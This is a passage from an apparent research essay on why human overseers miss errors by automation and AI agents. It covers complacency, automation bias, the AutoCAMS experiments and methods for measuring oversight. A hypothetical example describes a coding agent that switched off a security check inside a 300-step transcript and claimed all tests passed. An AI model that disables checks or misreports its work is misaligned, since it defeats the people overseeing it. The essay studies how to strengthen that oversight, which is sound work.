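The evidence for the carelessness loop is weaker. Students' trust rose while the aid kept working, as the model predicts, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly. A longer run of success did not lead to more errors either. Among students who had not seen an early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. In the first experiment, students opened fewer readings over time, but they dropped the merely useful ones and kept opening the necessary ones. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than becoming careless.

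A laboratory session may be too short for carelessness to develop. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects build up over months or years in real work. Carelessness may also grow in some people and not in others, so that an average hides it. An AutoCAMS experiment on fatigue provides some evidence for this.

### Why tired operators checked more

In that experiment, 32 engineering students each worked one session during the day and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of each student's second session, which was during the day for half of them and at night for the other half.

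Seven of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it. These seven had opened 75.5% of the necessary readings on average, and they checked less as the session went on. The nine who rejected the diagnosis had opened 94.9% and stayed careful. For the wrong diagnosis itself, those who followed it had opened 61.5% of the necessary readings on average, and those who rejected it had opened 100%. This pattern fits a carelessness loop that affects only some people, though it could also mean that less conscientious students tire of checking sooner. Unopened evidence also explains these errors better than it explains those in the first 2012 experiment, so the mix of routes to error seems to vary even between similar experiments.

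Tired students checked more, although the researchers had thought they might save effort by checking less. The students opened 97% of the necessary readings at night and 92% during the day, and took 22.7 seconds to act on a diagnosis at night, compared with 19.6 during the day. Only one of the 16 students who saw the wrong diagnosis at night followed it.

The students took extra care at night, but they responded more slowly to the icon and found the work more of an effort. They seem to have known they were impaired and put more of their effort into the most important job. Checking may also have helped them stay awake, in which case the benefit might disappear in a busier job where they didn't need to look for something to do.

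This result doesn't fit a simple reading of the model, in which anything that strains attention makes people check less. People partly control where they direct their attention, and knowing they might make a mistake can make them more careful. The AutoCAMS experiments can't show how much workload matters, because the participants always had the same side tasks. The main support for that part of the model is still the earlier research on monitoring.

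The result also shouldn't reassure anyone who employs tired overseers, because one night without sleep in a paid experiment with an interesting task is very different from months of approving an agent's routine commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists fatigue from tedious oversight among the problems designers should prevent.

### What the model leaves out

Parasuraman and Manzey recognized that their model doesn't cover automation bias that is unrelated to attention, or people who lack the knowledge to verify the automation's output.

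The first limit excludes most discounting. The student who could report all the contradictory readings had paid attention to them, so a lapse of attention can't explain why he followed the aid. A person might follow an aid despite contradictory readings because they think it has information they lack, or because a mistake is easier to defend if the machine made it first. Skitka's students made more errors if they felt that the panel relieved them of responsibility. That feeling could have led them to check less or to follow the panel despite what they saw, and the model covers only the first possibility. The model therefore unites complacency with only part of automation bias. The size of that part depends on how common discounting is outside the laboratory, which is hard to estimate from one student out of 11.

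The AutoCAMS experiments were designed to avoid the second limit. The researchers trained people for hours and tested them before the main session. In the first 2012 experiment, before the students used the aid, they correctly diagnosed between 81% and 87% of faults, depending on the group. Almost anyone who paid attention to the right readings could tell that the aid was wrong.

People who oversee AI systems often don't have that much knowledge. A rater without legal training might look up the tax rule, read it carefully and still not see that the chatbot has misapplied it. Someone asked to judge a long mathematical proof might read every line and not know whether it is correct. These people are not complacent, because they have done all the checking they can, and paying closer attention would not help them much.

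Overseers who accept the AI's answer may not be biased. If the AI is right more often than they are, following it is their best way to be right. But their approval then provides almost no protection against the AI's mistakes. An organization that counts such approvals as independent checks will overestimate how safe it is, even if every overseer is diligent.

Lack of knowledge also makes it harder to tell which route led to an error. In the recall study, the researchers classified people as discounting the evidence if they had opened all of it, could report it and still followed the aid. This classification works only if people know what the evidence means. A rater who can repeat a tax rule but doesn't understand that it contradicts the answer would look the same as one who understood the contradiction and discounted it.

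This limit matters more as AI systems produce work that their overseers could not have done themselves. Overseers may also lose knowledge they once had. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing degrades the abilities it requires, which extends Bainbridge's point that skills decay without use.

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues provides a small test of this. After the researchers took the aid away, students diagnosed faults faster than before they started using it. But those whose aid had also carried out the repairs became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range, while the other aided students improved. The students had practiced diagnosis all day by checking the aid's answers, and they got worse only at the work the aid had done for them. This decline came after just two hours with the aid. An overseer who stops checking an AI system's work also loses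 the practice at diagnosis, and may eventually be unable to check it.

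## Does the evidence show two failures or one?

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, automation complacency and automation bias both come from a single tendency to pay less attention to a particular automated system. This suggests that people who have seen a system fail in one way should become more careful with everything it does. In two training experiments from Manzey's laboratory, however, people became more careful only about the part that had failed.

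### Training on one kind of failure

The aid in the AutoCAMS simulation raises an alarm when a fault occurs and proposes a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues tested whether failures of the alarm would change how people treated the diagnoses. They trained 23 engineering students and warned all of them that the aid could fail. For about half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter gave them feedback so that they would know about both misses. For the rest, the aid worked perfectly.

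The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. To measure how closely the students watched while the aid was silent, the researchers counted their clicks on the system's readings in the two minutes before each of the first nine faults. Students who had experienced missed faults in training averaged 19.06 clicks a minute, and the others averaged 14.43. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18.2% of the students with that experience made an omission error, compared with 80% of those without it. (These figures match two of 11 students and eight of ten, so they seem to leave out two of the 23.)

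The training made no difference to how thoroughly the students checked diagnoses. On average, they opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify one. Overall, 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and they were split almost equally between the groups. Students who made omission errors were no more likely than the others to follow it. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent.

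They also summarize an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which had the opposite pattern. The aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training. These students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail, but did not look at the readings more often while it was silent. That last result is less certain because it came from an exploratory analysis.

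Together, the experiments show that people can learn to distrust one function of an aid without distrusting the others. An engineer who has caught an AI monitor missing a fault might read more of the transcripts it does not flag but still accept its explanations of the ones it does flag.

But this doesn't quite show that complacency and automation bias are different failures. Someone who opens only 60% of the necessary readings is complacent about the diagnoses, and about 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. So the experiments mainly separate complacency about alarms from complacency about diagnoses. The students' caution also matched what they had seen. Those whose aid missed faults in training had never seen it give a wrong diagnosis, so they had no particular reason to check its diagnoses more. A single process of learning from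 failures, working separately for alarms and diagnoses, would produce the same results.

The study also provides only limited evidence that the two types of error are independent. Only six students avoided the commission error, and each student had one chance to make it. With about a dozen people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a training effect of 20 or 30 percentage points. By the time the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, both groups had worked with it through two missed faults, so they no longer differed much in experience. The high error rate in both groups does suggest that encountering missed faults teaches people little about checking diagnoses.

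### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two kinds of failure directly. Earlier comparisons had been hard to interpret because people had more reason to expect one kind of error than the other. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system, some with an aid and a control group without one throughout. The aid's advice was perfect for several trials and then unexpectedly either wrong or missing.

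Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. When advice was missing, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency. They conclude that automation bias is the bigger problem.

The two failures clearly differed in how much harm they did, but they could have had the same cause. Someone with no diagnosis has to look at the evidence to find one, while someone given a wrong diagnosis can simply accept it. Wrong advice would therefore do more damage than no advice, even if both people had become equally careless.

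Missing advice also differs from a missed alarm, which can hide the fact that anything is wrong. When the AutoCAMS aid missed a fault, four in five of the students who had no experience of such misses failed to respond in time. That is close to the 74% who followed the wrong diagnosis. A missed alarm may therefore do as much harm as bad advice if nothing else prompts the person to look.

### Reliance and compliance

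In research on alarms, Joachim Meyer made a similar distinction in 2004 between compliance (acting when a system gives an alert) and reliance (taking no action while it is silent). Both can be sensible, but too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

How much a person should comply with a system's alerts depends on its positive predictive value, the probability that there is a problem when it gives an alert. How much they should rely on the absence of an alert depends on its negative predictive value, the probability that there is no problem when it gives no alert.

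Suppose an AI monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, ten of which contain a real problem. It flags eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless transcripts. Its positive predictive value is 8/48, or about 17%, and its negative predictive value is 950/952, or about 99.8%. An overseer could reasonably doubt every flag and still trust the monitor when it doesn't flag a transcript, although the overseer would then miss two transcripts with real problems.

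If people followed this logic, false alarms that lowered the positive predictive value would reduce only compliance, and misses that lowered the negative predictive value would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found in experiments that misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

The systems in those experiments made only one type of error, which might have exaggerated the difference. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler therefore tested systems that made both types in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students searched blurred grids of nine digits, shown for two seconds each, for the number 3, which stood for a threat. In some blocks of trials, a red cue before the grid meant "threat" and a green cue meant "no threat". One cue was right 90% of the time in every group, and the other was right 75% or 95%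 of the time, depending on the group. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted the students' readiness to report a threat, compared with blocks without cues.

Students responded to the red cue about equally whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. But they used the green cue only when the red one was very reliable. When the red cue was right 75% of the time, they did not rely on the green cue at all, even though it was right 90% of the time.

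Reliance and compliance therefore seem to be distinct but not independent. It is unclear why false alarms affect both. People may notice false alarms more than misses, although in this experiment both cues were visible and the students got feedback after every trial. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them more cautious. The lack of an effect on compliance is also uncertain, because that comparison involved only 30 students.

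The spillover from false alarms is compatible with the 2006 training experiment, in which wrong diagnoses did not make students watch more closely while the aid was silent. The aid misdiagnosed the faults in those cases, but each fault was real, so the students had no reason to doubt the alarms.

The students in the cue experiment also trusted the cues too little, and would have done better by always following them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how distrust of one signal affects the use of another than of complacency and automation bias, which involve relying on automation too much.

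### What the two failures share

Muir and Moray (1996) also found that distrust can spread. When one function of an automatic component in a simulated pasteurization plant worked badly, participants trusted the component's other function less, though their distrust did not extend to separate components. The AutoCAMS aid is a single component with two functions, so its users' distrust should have spread from one function to the other.

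The difference may arise because Muir and Moray's finding is about how much people said they trusted the automation, whereas the AutoCAMS researchers recorded what people checked. Slides published by the National Academies in 2021 describe complacency and automation bias as results of trusting automation too much, but add that trust and actual dependence on automation are often only weakly correlated. An operator might trust the whole aid less after a failure and still check only the part that failed.

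Several conditions also make both failures worse. The first-failure effect occurs whether a system gives wrong advice or stops working without warning. How much of the job the automation does also matters. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, cites his meta-analysis with Onnasch, Manzey and Li, which found that more extensive automation helped people more when it worked and hurt them more when it failed. This applies both to automation that assesses a situation and to automation that decides or acts.

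One experiment Wickens describes shows how hard it can be to separate the two categories. People moved a simulated robotic arm toward a target by hand, by following a guidance line on a screen, or by supervising an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials with correct coordinates, the seventh used wrong ones that sent the arm toward a table. Someone who steered along the wrong line made a commission error, and someone who failed to stop the autopilot made an omission error, though both errors came from the same bad coordinates. Wickens calls the effect complacency in both cases. The autopilot's failure caused more trouble than the wrong line, which did little harm. So wrong guidance is not always worse than a failure that a person has to notice unaided.

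Workload is the best candidate for a condition that affects complacency and automation bias differently. In the flight simulations, complacency largely disappeared when people only had to monitor the gauges. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting a heart recording. If so, giving a rater only one task will not prevent automation bias. But a scan is much harder to interpret than a gauge, so some of these people may have lacked the knowledge to reject a wrong automated reading. The different results may therefore reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than a difference between complacency and bias.

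### Is complacency just a label?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence can disprove them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. If complacency is only a label for missing things, it makes little sense to ask whether it is distinct from automation bias.

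Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust separately from performance and test predictions about them. Their reply was about these related concepts, so it defended complacency only indirectly. The AutoCAMS measure of checking is a more direct answer to the objection, and its results can contradict predictions, as they did when tired operators checked more.

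But the measure predicts errors better for diagnoses than for alarms. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the necessary readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. With alarms, the training made students watch more and miss less, but those who caught the first fault the alarm missed had not watched significantly more than those who didn't catch it. With so few students, the experiment could have failed to detect a real difference. Still, it supports complacency more strongly as an explanation of commission errors than of omission errors.

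Dekker and Hollnagel's point about stretching a concept too far is harder to answer. Alberdi et al. (2009) reviewed how people using alerting tools make omission errors, drawing on a case study of computer-assisted cancer detection. They found "complacency" too simple an explanation. A radiologist who sees an ambiguous spot might examine it closely and then decide it is harmless partly because the computer did not mark it. If the computer usually marks cancers, the missing mark is evidence that the spot is harmless, and the radiologist may be wrong without having been careless. Calling every omission error complacency hides the difference between a person who did not look and one who looked and gave some weight to the missing mark.

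### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into weak and strong forms. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system, or its silence, without checking accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. They say that weak bias resembles complacency and amounts to negligence when the stakes are high. They describe strong bias as deference, which they think is wrong because it interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to use their own judgment.

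An error counts as automation bias only if the evidence against the system was accessible, meaning that a person with the expertise their role requires could have recognized the contradiction with reasonable effort. Errors made under an unreasonable workload are also excluded. The term is therefore partly a judgment about blame, which creates a problem for research on complacency. Experiments have found complacency mainly when people were busy, and researchers cannot tell from a click log how much work is too much.

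One objection is that strong bias may be rational for someone who is unsure of their own view and knows the AI is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust depends on how much trust the system deserves, not on people's confidence in themselves. They cite a study by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38.

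The reply works better for a pattern of decisions than for any single one. If an AI is right nine times out of ten, following it can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong, so a bad result does not prove bias. The pathologists' changes did slightly more harm than good, which suggests that they deferred too readily but doesn't show which of the 38 decisions were unreasonable at the time. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a clearer, hypothetical case. A loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy but accepts the AI's high-risk label, despite knowing that the AI's training data included too few people with such incomes. The officer ignores a specific reason to doubt the AI in this case.

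Some experimental evidence also suggests that people defer to AI against their own judgment. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) ran a trust game in which players first judged from another player's past choices whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who were advised to cooperate and told the advice came from an AI. The same advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. These players had judged the evidence before they saw the advice, so a failure to look at it can't easily explain the difference.

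### How far the distinction holds

The distinction describes two tasks well: noticing a problem that a system has not flagged and checking an answer that it has given. People can improve at one without improving at the other, and failures in each can do different amounts of harm. Organizations should therefore not assume that an overseer who is good at finding unflagged problems will also be good at rejecting wrong answers.

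There is much weaker evidence that a different mental process causes each failure. The experiments used small groups, mostly of students, and often gave each person only one or two failures to catch, too few to establish whether people prone to one error are also prone to the other. Researchers can collect more data per person. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about aircraft conflicts, some of them with an aid that was 90% reliable. But people's responses to such frequent failures may reveal little about how they respond to rare ones.

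The case for separating complacency from discounting is stronger, because people could still discount their own reading of the evidence even if they checked everything. The trust game suggests that people do this when an AI disagrees with them, but players in a game have less at stake than a pathologist or a pilot, and it is unclear how many errors in real oversight come from discounting.

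## How can one tell which failure caused a missed error?

A missed error doesn't prove that the overseer was complacent, as Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000. If a system rarely fails, checking it rarely can be sensible, and someone who does so will miss some failures. As Aerossurance quotes them, calling behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design.

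### The well-calibrated observer

Moray and Inagaki compared operators with a well-calibrated observer, who looks at each source of information as often as that source's behavior requires. An operator who looks less often is complacent, and one who looks more often is skeptical. On this view, the evidence for complacency is how often operators look, not how many failures they catch.

They proposed using the sampling theorem from communications engineering to work out the right rate. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, sampling it 2W times per second is enough to reconstruct it. For example, if a gauge's fastest fluctuation takes 20 seconds, the well-calibrated observer looks every ten seconds. If a fault pushes the gauge into the red for four seconds and then clears, this observer has a 40% chance of looking during that time, and so misses 60% of such faults without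 being complacent.

The sampling theorem has serious limits as a standard for oversight. It bases the checking rate on how fast a signal fluctuates, so an oxygen gauge and a cabin-light gauge that fluctuate equally fast get the same number of looks, even though the oxygen matters more. It also doesn't account for the time and attention each look takes. It assumes regular fluctuation, whereas automation often works steadily for months and then fails once. A transcript doesn't fluctuate, so the theorem can't be used to set a rate for checking it.

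*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* factors in penalties when scoring how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently by the model's measure, but they became more efficient over time. The paper treats this as evidence against complacency, which should have made them less efficient, but people can improve and still check too little.

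The same behavior can look reasonable or complacent depending on the standard used to judge it. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and they divided their attention about equally among the displays. That is reasonable if the best strategy doesn't depend on reliability. If less reliable displays deserve more checking, these people checked the least reliable display too little or the most reliable one too much.

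### Where people actually look

The SEEV model predicts where people will look, which may differ from where they should. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and Wickens gives the formula as a sum:

attention to an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

People look more at an area if it stands out, if they expect to see something new there, or if it matters to their task. They look less at an area that takes effort to reach. Wickens and Sebok report that predictions from a model of these four factors correlated at 0.85 with how pilots divided their attention in a realistic simulation of a Boeing 747 cockpit.

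SEEV helps to separate an overseer's choices from a designer's. An engineer may skip step 212 because of expectancy, since the agent has always handled such steps well. Or the engineer may miss the step because of salience and effort, since it sits inside a collapsed log that takes several clicks to open. Moray and Inagaki's objection to blaming operators for poor design applies to the second case.

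Expectancy seems to matter a good deal. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 25 studies of pilots facing unexpected events in flight simulators. Pilots missed 48% of events that were the first surprise in an experiment, compared with 29% of later ones. The difference came from events outside the window, because pilots missed 41% of events on the cockpit displays in both cases.

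A version of SEEV also predicted how often people would steer the simulated robotic arm into danger after its coordinates went wrong. The correlation was 0.97, but it rests on only three points, one for each way of controlling the arm, which could easily line up by chance. People did worse than the model predicted. Wickens explains that they were looking at the display without paying attention to it, so a model of scanning can account for only part of the problem.

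### A standard from the task itself

The AutoCAMS experiments allow a more direct reply to Moray and Inagaki, because the task sets a standard for checking. People in the study by Bahner and colleagues opened only about 60% of the readings they needed. Their failure was ordering repairs without the evidence that could have shown the diagnosis to be wrong, rather than looking less often than some ideal rate.

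The reply is weaker for alarms because Bahner and colleagues had no standard for how many clicks were enough when the aid gave no alarm. They could show that one group watched less than the other, but not that either watched too little.

Even for diagnoses, the standard specifies what it takes to verify an answer, not whether verifying it is worth the effort. The researchers had warned everyone to cross-check the aid, so people who skipped readings were not following instructions. But an instruction to check everything may be unreasonable, and overseers of AI agents often get such instructions.

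### When is a check worth making?

A simple rule covers both the benefits and the costs of checking. Let *p* be the probability that the work contains an error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, *d* the chance that the check catches an error that is there, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The rule assumes that catching the error avoids the whole loss.

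Suppose that 1% of a coding agent's tasks contain a serious security fault, which would cost the company $50,000 if missed. Reading a whole transcript takes an engineer an hour, costs $100 and catches 60% of such faults. This prevents an average loss of 0.01 × $50,000 × 0.6 = $300 per task, so the reading is well worth the $100.

If a better agent makes this mistake in only 0.1% of tasks, the same reading prevents an average loss of $30 and is no longer worth its $100 cost. An engineer who skips it will eventually let a fault through without having been complacent. But if the engineer could catch 40% of the faults by spending six minutes, at a cost of $10, on just the steps that affect security, that shorter check would prevent an average loss of $20. It would still be worth its cost, so an engineer who skipped it too would be complacent.

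The engineer's skill also matters. If an engineer knows so little about security that a full reading would catch only 10% of the faults, the reading prevents an average loss of $50 even with the worse agent, so it again isn't worth $100. Telling this engineer to be more diligent would waste money. The company needs to train them or find another reviewer.

People can break the rule in two ways that call for different responses. Gemma Innes-Jones, a consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance summarizes, proposed replacing the label "complacency" with two questions about whether the person perceived the risk and how much risk they would tolerate. An overseer may underestimate *p*, or may know it and accept a loss that falls mostly on someone else. An engineer whose bonus depends on closing tickets has a reason to accept that loss.

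People easily underestimate *p* because they take the failures they miss for successes. Aerossurance describes a near miss involving British railway workers who had walked along a line earlier in the day while trains were running. Nothing had happened, so they assumed that walking back the same way would be safe. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect among 73 people who monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed only twice, with one miss and one false alarm. Trust in the automation rose among people who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. An overseer who underestimates *p* can therefore follow the checking rule and still check too little.

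The effort of checking seems to affect behavior as the rule suggests. According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that reviews of AI-written code become rubber stamps because real scrutiny takes too much effort, so agents should do the reviewing. But that effort justifies skipping a review only if it outweighs the expected loss from missed errors. For a change to a payment system, an hour of an engineer's time may be small compared with that loss.

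### Three chances to miss an error

The rule gives a standard for how much to check, but *d* hides several different problems. To catch an error, an overseer has to open the decisive evidence, recognize what it means and act on it. The chance of catching the error is the product of three factors:

P(catch) = P(open) × P(recognize, once opened) × P(act, once recognized)

Rarely opening the evidence is typical of complacency, but automation bias can also cause it, if people stop looking because an automated answer seems to settle the matter. If people open the evidence but don't recognize the problem, they may have looked without noticing it, or they may lack the skill to spot it. If they recognize the problem and still go along with the AI, they are probably discounting the evidence, though they may also be afraid to delay a release.

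Suppose the engineer skimming the 300-step transcript has a 20% chance of opening step 212, where the agent switched off the security check. Suppose also that an engineer who opens that step has a 70% chance of realizing what it means, and one who realizes it has a 95% chance of stopping the release. The engineer would then catch the fault about 13% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.95).

The rater who sees the wrong tax answer and the grader's verdict of "correct" might instead have the text of the tax rule one click away. Suppose the rater has a 90% chance of opening the rule and then an 80% chance of seeing that it contradicts the answer. The rater may still assume that the verdict reflects some exception to the rule, and so have only a 40% chance of overruling it. The rater would then catch the error 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 29% of the time.

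To compare possible improvements, suppose a company could halve the gap between any one factor and 100%, for example by raising a 20% chance to 60%. All of these numbers are invented.

| | Transcript | Rated answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the evidence | 20% | 90% |
| Recognizes it, once opened | 70% | 80% |
| Acts, once it is recognized | 95% | 40% |
| **Catches the error** | **13%** | **29%** |
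| Catches it if opening improves | 40% | 30% |
| Catches it if recognition improves | 16% | 32% |
| Catches it if acting improves | 14% | 50% |

In the transcript case, getting the engineer to open the right step triples the chance of catching the fault, and the other improvements barely help. In the rated-answer case, making the rater more willing to overrule the verdict helps most, and giving the rater more evidence would do almost nothing.

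These conclusions depend on the numbers. A rater who had to find the tax rule without a link might open it only 30% of the time, and failing to open it would then be the biggest problem. A rater without legal training might recognize the contradiction only 20% of the time, and would catch just 18% of the errors even if they always acted on what they recognized.

The factors can also affect each other. If a manager orders the engineer to open all 300 steps but allows no extra time, the chance of opening step 212 rises to 100%, but the chance of recognizing the problem might fall from 70% to 20%. The engineer would then catch the fault 19% of the time, which is hardly better than before. The six-minute check of security steps does much better because the engineer opens step 212 without having to divide their attention among so many others.

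### How to test for each failure

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* includes behavioral monitoring among its methods for supporting oversight and treats the quality of oversight as something to measure. An organization could estimate the three factors for real overseers by combining five methods, each of which leaves a gap that another can partly fill.

An organization can seed the work with known errors and count how many the overseers catch. The catch rate doesn't show why they missed the others, but varying how visible the errors are helps. Dissanayake and colleagues had people use a coding agent to write functions under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way the visible tests did not expose, or defective in a way that made those tests fail. Someone who misses only the hidden defect may have relied on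 the tests or lacked the skill to find it without them. Someone who accepts code despite failing tests has either ignored the warning or not looked at it.

The test also needs plenty of sound work, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI law, warns that measures against automation bias may lead people to discount AI outputs too much. It adds that because the law's purpose is to reduce risk, the law may give AI providers an incentive to encourage such discounting. Counting how often overseers reject sound work would reveal the problem.

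Logs of clicks, scrolling and eye movements show who opened the decisive evidence, but not whether they understood it or why others left it unopened. Someone who didn't open it may have been careless, judged the check not worth the time, or not known that it mattered.

Researchers can still use logs to distinguish different causes of the same mistake. In a study by Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, people guided a convoy with help from an agent that suggested route changes. Participants saw none, some or a lot of the agent's reasoning. Those who saw none and those who saw a lot both accepted wrong suggestions. From participants' eye movements and performance, Wright and colleagues concluded that the first group was probably complacent and the second was probably overwhelmed by the information. More information might have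 helped the first group but would have made things worse for the second.

In a **recall probe**, overseers report, right after a decision, what the evidence showed and whether it agreed with the AI. As with the students in the AutoCAMS recall study, poor recall suggests that they looked at the evidence without taking it in. Their view of whether it agreed with the AI helps to separate lack of skill from discounting. Someone who reports the tax rule correctly but thinks it supports the answer probably lacks skill, while someone who knew that it contradicted the answer and still approved was discounting it. People may still misremember, and the question may make them notice a contradiction they had missed. It also puts them on their guard, so the probes should come at the end of a session or follow only a few of the decisions.

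The most direct test for automation bias is to hide the automated verdict from a random half of the overseers and keep the work otherwise the same. For a transcript, this could mean removing the agent's closing summary and its claim that all tests passed. Any difference between the two halves is the effect of the verdict, and the logs and probes show which factor it changed. If people open more evidence when the verdict is hidden, the verdict was stopping their search. If they open just as little, the problem is more likely to be complacency about the work itself.

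An **unaided control** group does the task with no AI output. Raters answer the tax question themselves from the rule, and engineers look for security faults in the finished code without the transcript. If they do badly too, automation is not the main problem. The task may be too hard for them, or they may be careless with or without AI. To help separate these possibilities, researchers can show people only the decisive evidence, give them plenty of time, and ask whether anything is wrong. Anyone who still can't tell lacks the skill. A correct answer doesn't prove that someone was careless earlier, because the follow-up points them to evidence they may have missed among 300 steps for other reasons.

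Suppose 100 raters see the wrong tax answer with the wrong verdict, and another 100 see the answer alone. The counts below are also invented.

| | Verdict shown | Verdict hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the rule | 90 | 95 |
| Reported that it contradicted the answer | 72 | 76 |
| Rejected the answer | 29 | 68 |

Showing the verdict led to 39 fewer catches. It had little effect on whether people opened the rule or recognized the contradiction, so most of the lost catches came from discounting. In both groups, about 20% of those who opened the rule failed to recognize the contradiction, so the verdict probably didn't cause those failures. If 12 of the 18 people who failed to recognize it with the verdict shown also fail the follow-up test, lack of skill accounts for most of those 18 failures.

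The hardest practical problem is how often to seed errors. Frequent errors make overseers more careful than usual, and rare ones provide very little data per person. Foroughi and colleagues chose realism and had the automation miss only once, and 34% of their 73 participants caught the miss. The margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points either way. An organization that seeds one error per person would need about 160 overseers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 30% to 45%. Few teams are that large, so most would have to spread the seeded errors over months of ordinary work or pool their results with other teams.

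## What fails when people monitor agents and read their transcripts?

People who oversee coding agents usually check the work, but often in ways that could not expose the error. Dissanayake and colleagues found this in an experiment in which 36 participants with at least basic Python skills each produced six short functions with an agent. Two functions had correct code, two had silent defects that the automatic checks missed, and two had visible defects that made the checks fail. When the checks failed, a comment pointed out the problem.

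Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. One function, for instance, was meant to calculate what each member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, would reveal the error, while rerunning the supplied example would not.

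Participants readily spotted the visible defects, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 unfixed cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence gave almost no indication of whether a silent defect remained.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the difference doesn't show how much a longer search would have helped.

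### Where the 43 misses happened

The researchers used logs of tests, edits and messages to trace how far checking got in each task. Their counts allow the 43 unfixed defects to be sorted by the stage at which checking failed.

| What the participant did | Unfixed defects |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
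| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not understand it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. But in 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones.

These counts also give measured rates for the three steps at which an error can be missed. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks (49%), recognized the defect in 30 of those 35 (86%) and fixed it in 26 of those 30 (87%). They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. If participants failed to produce evidence half as often, the share of defects fixed through targeted tests would rise from 37% to 55%. Halving the failure rate for either recognizing the defect or fixing it would raise that share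 only to about 40%.

This suggests poor sampling, where people examined the wrong evidence, more than deference. At most four of the 43 cases could be discounting, and even in those the participants may have tried to repair the code and failed.

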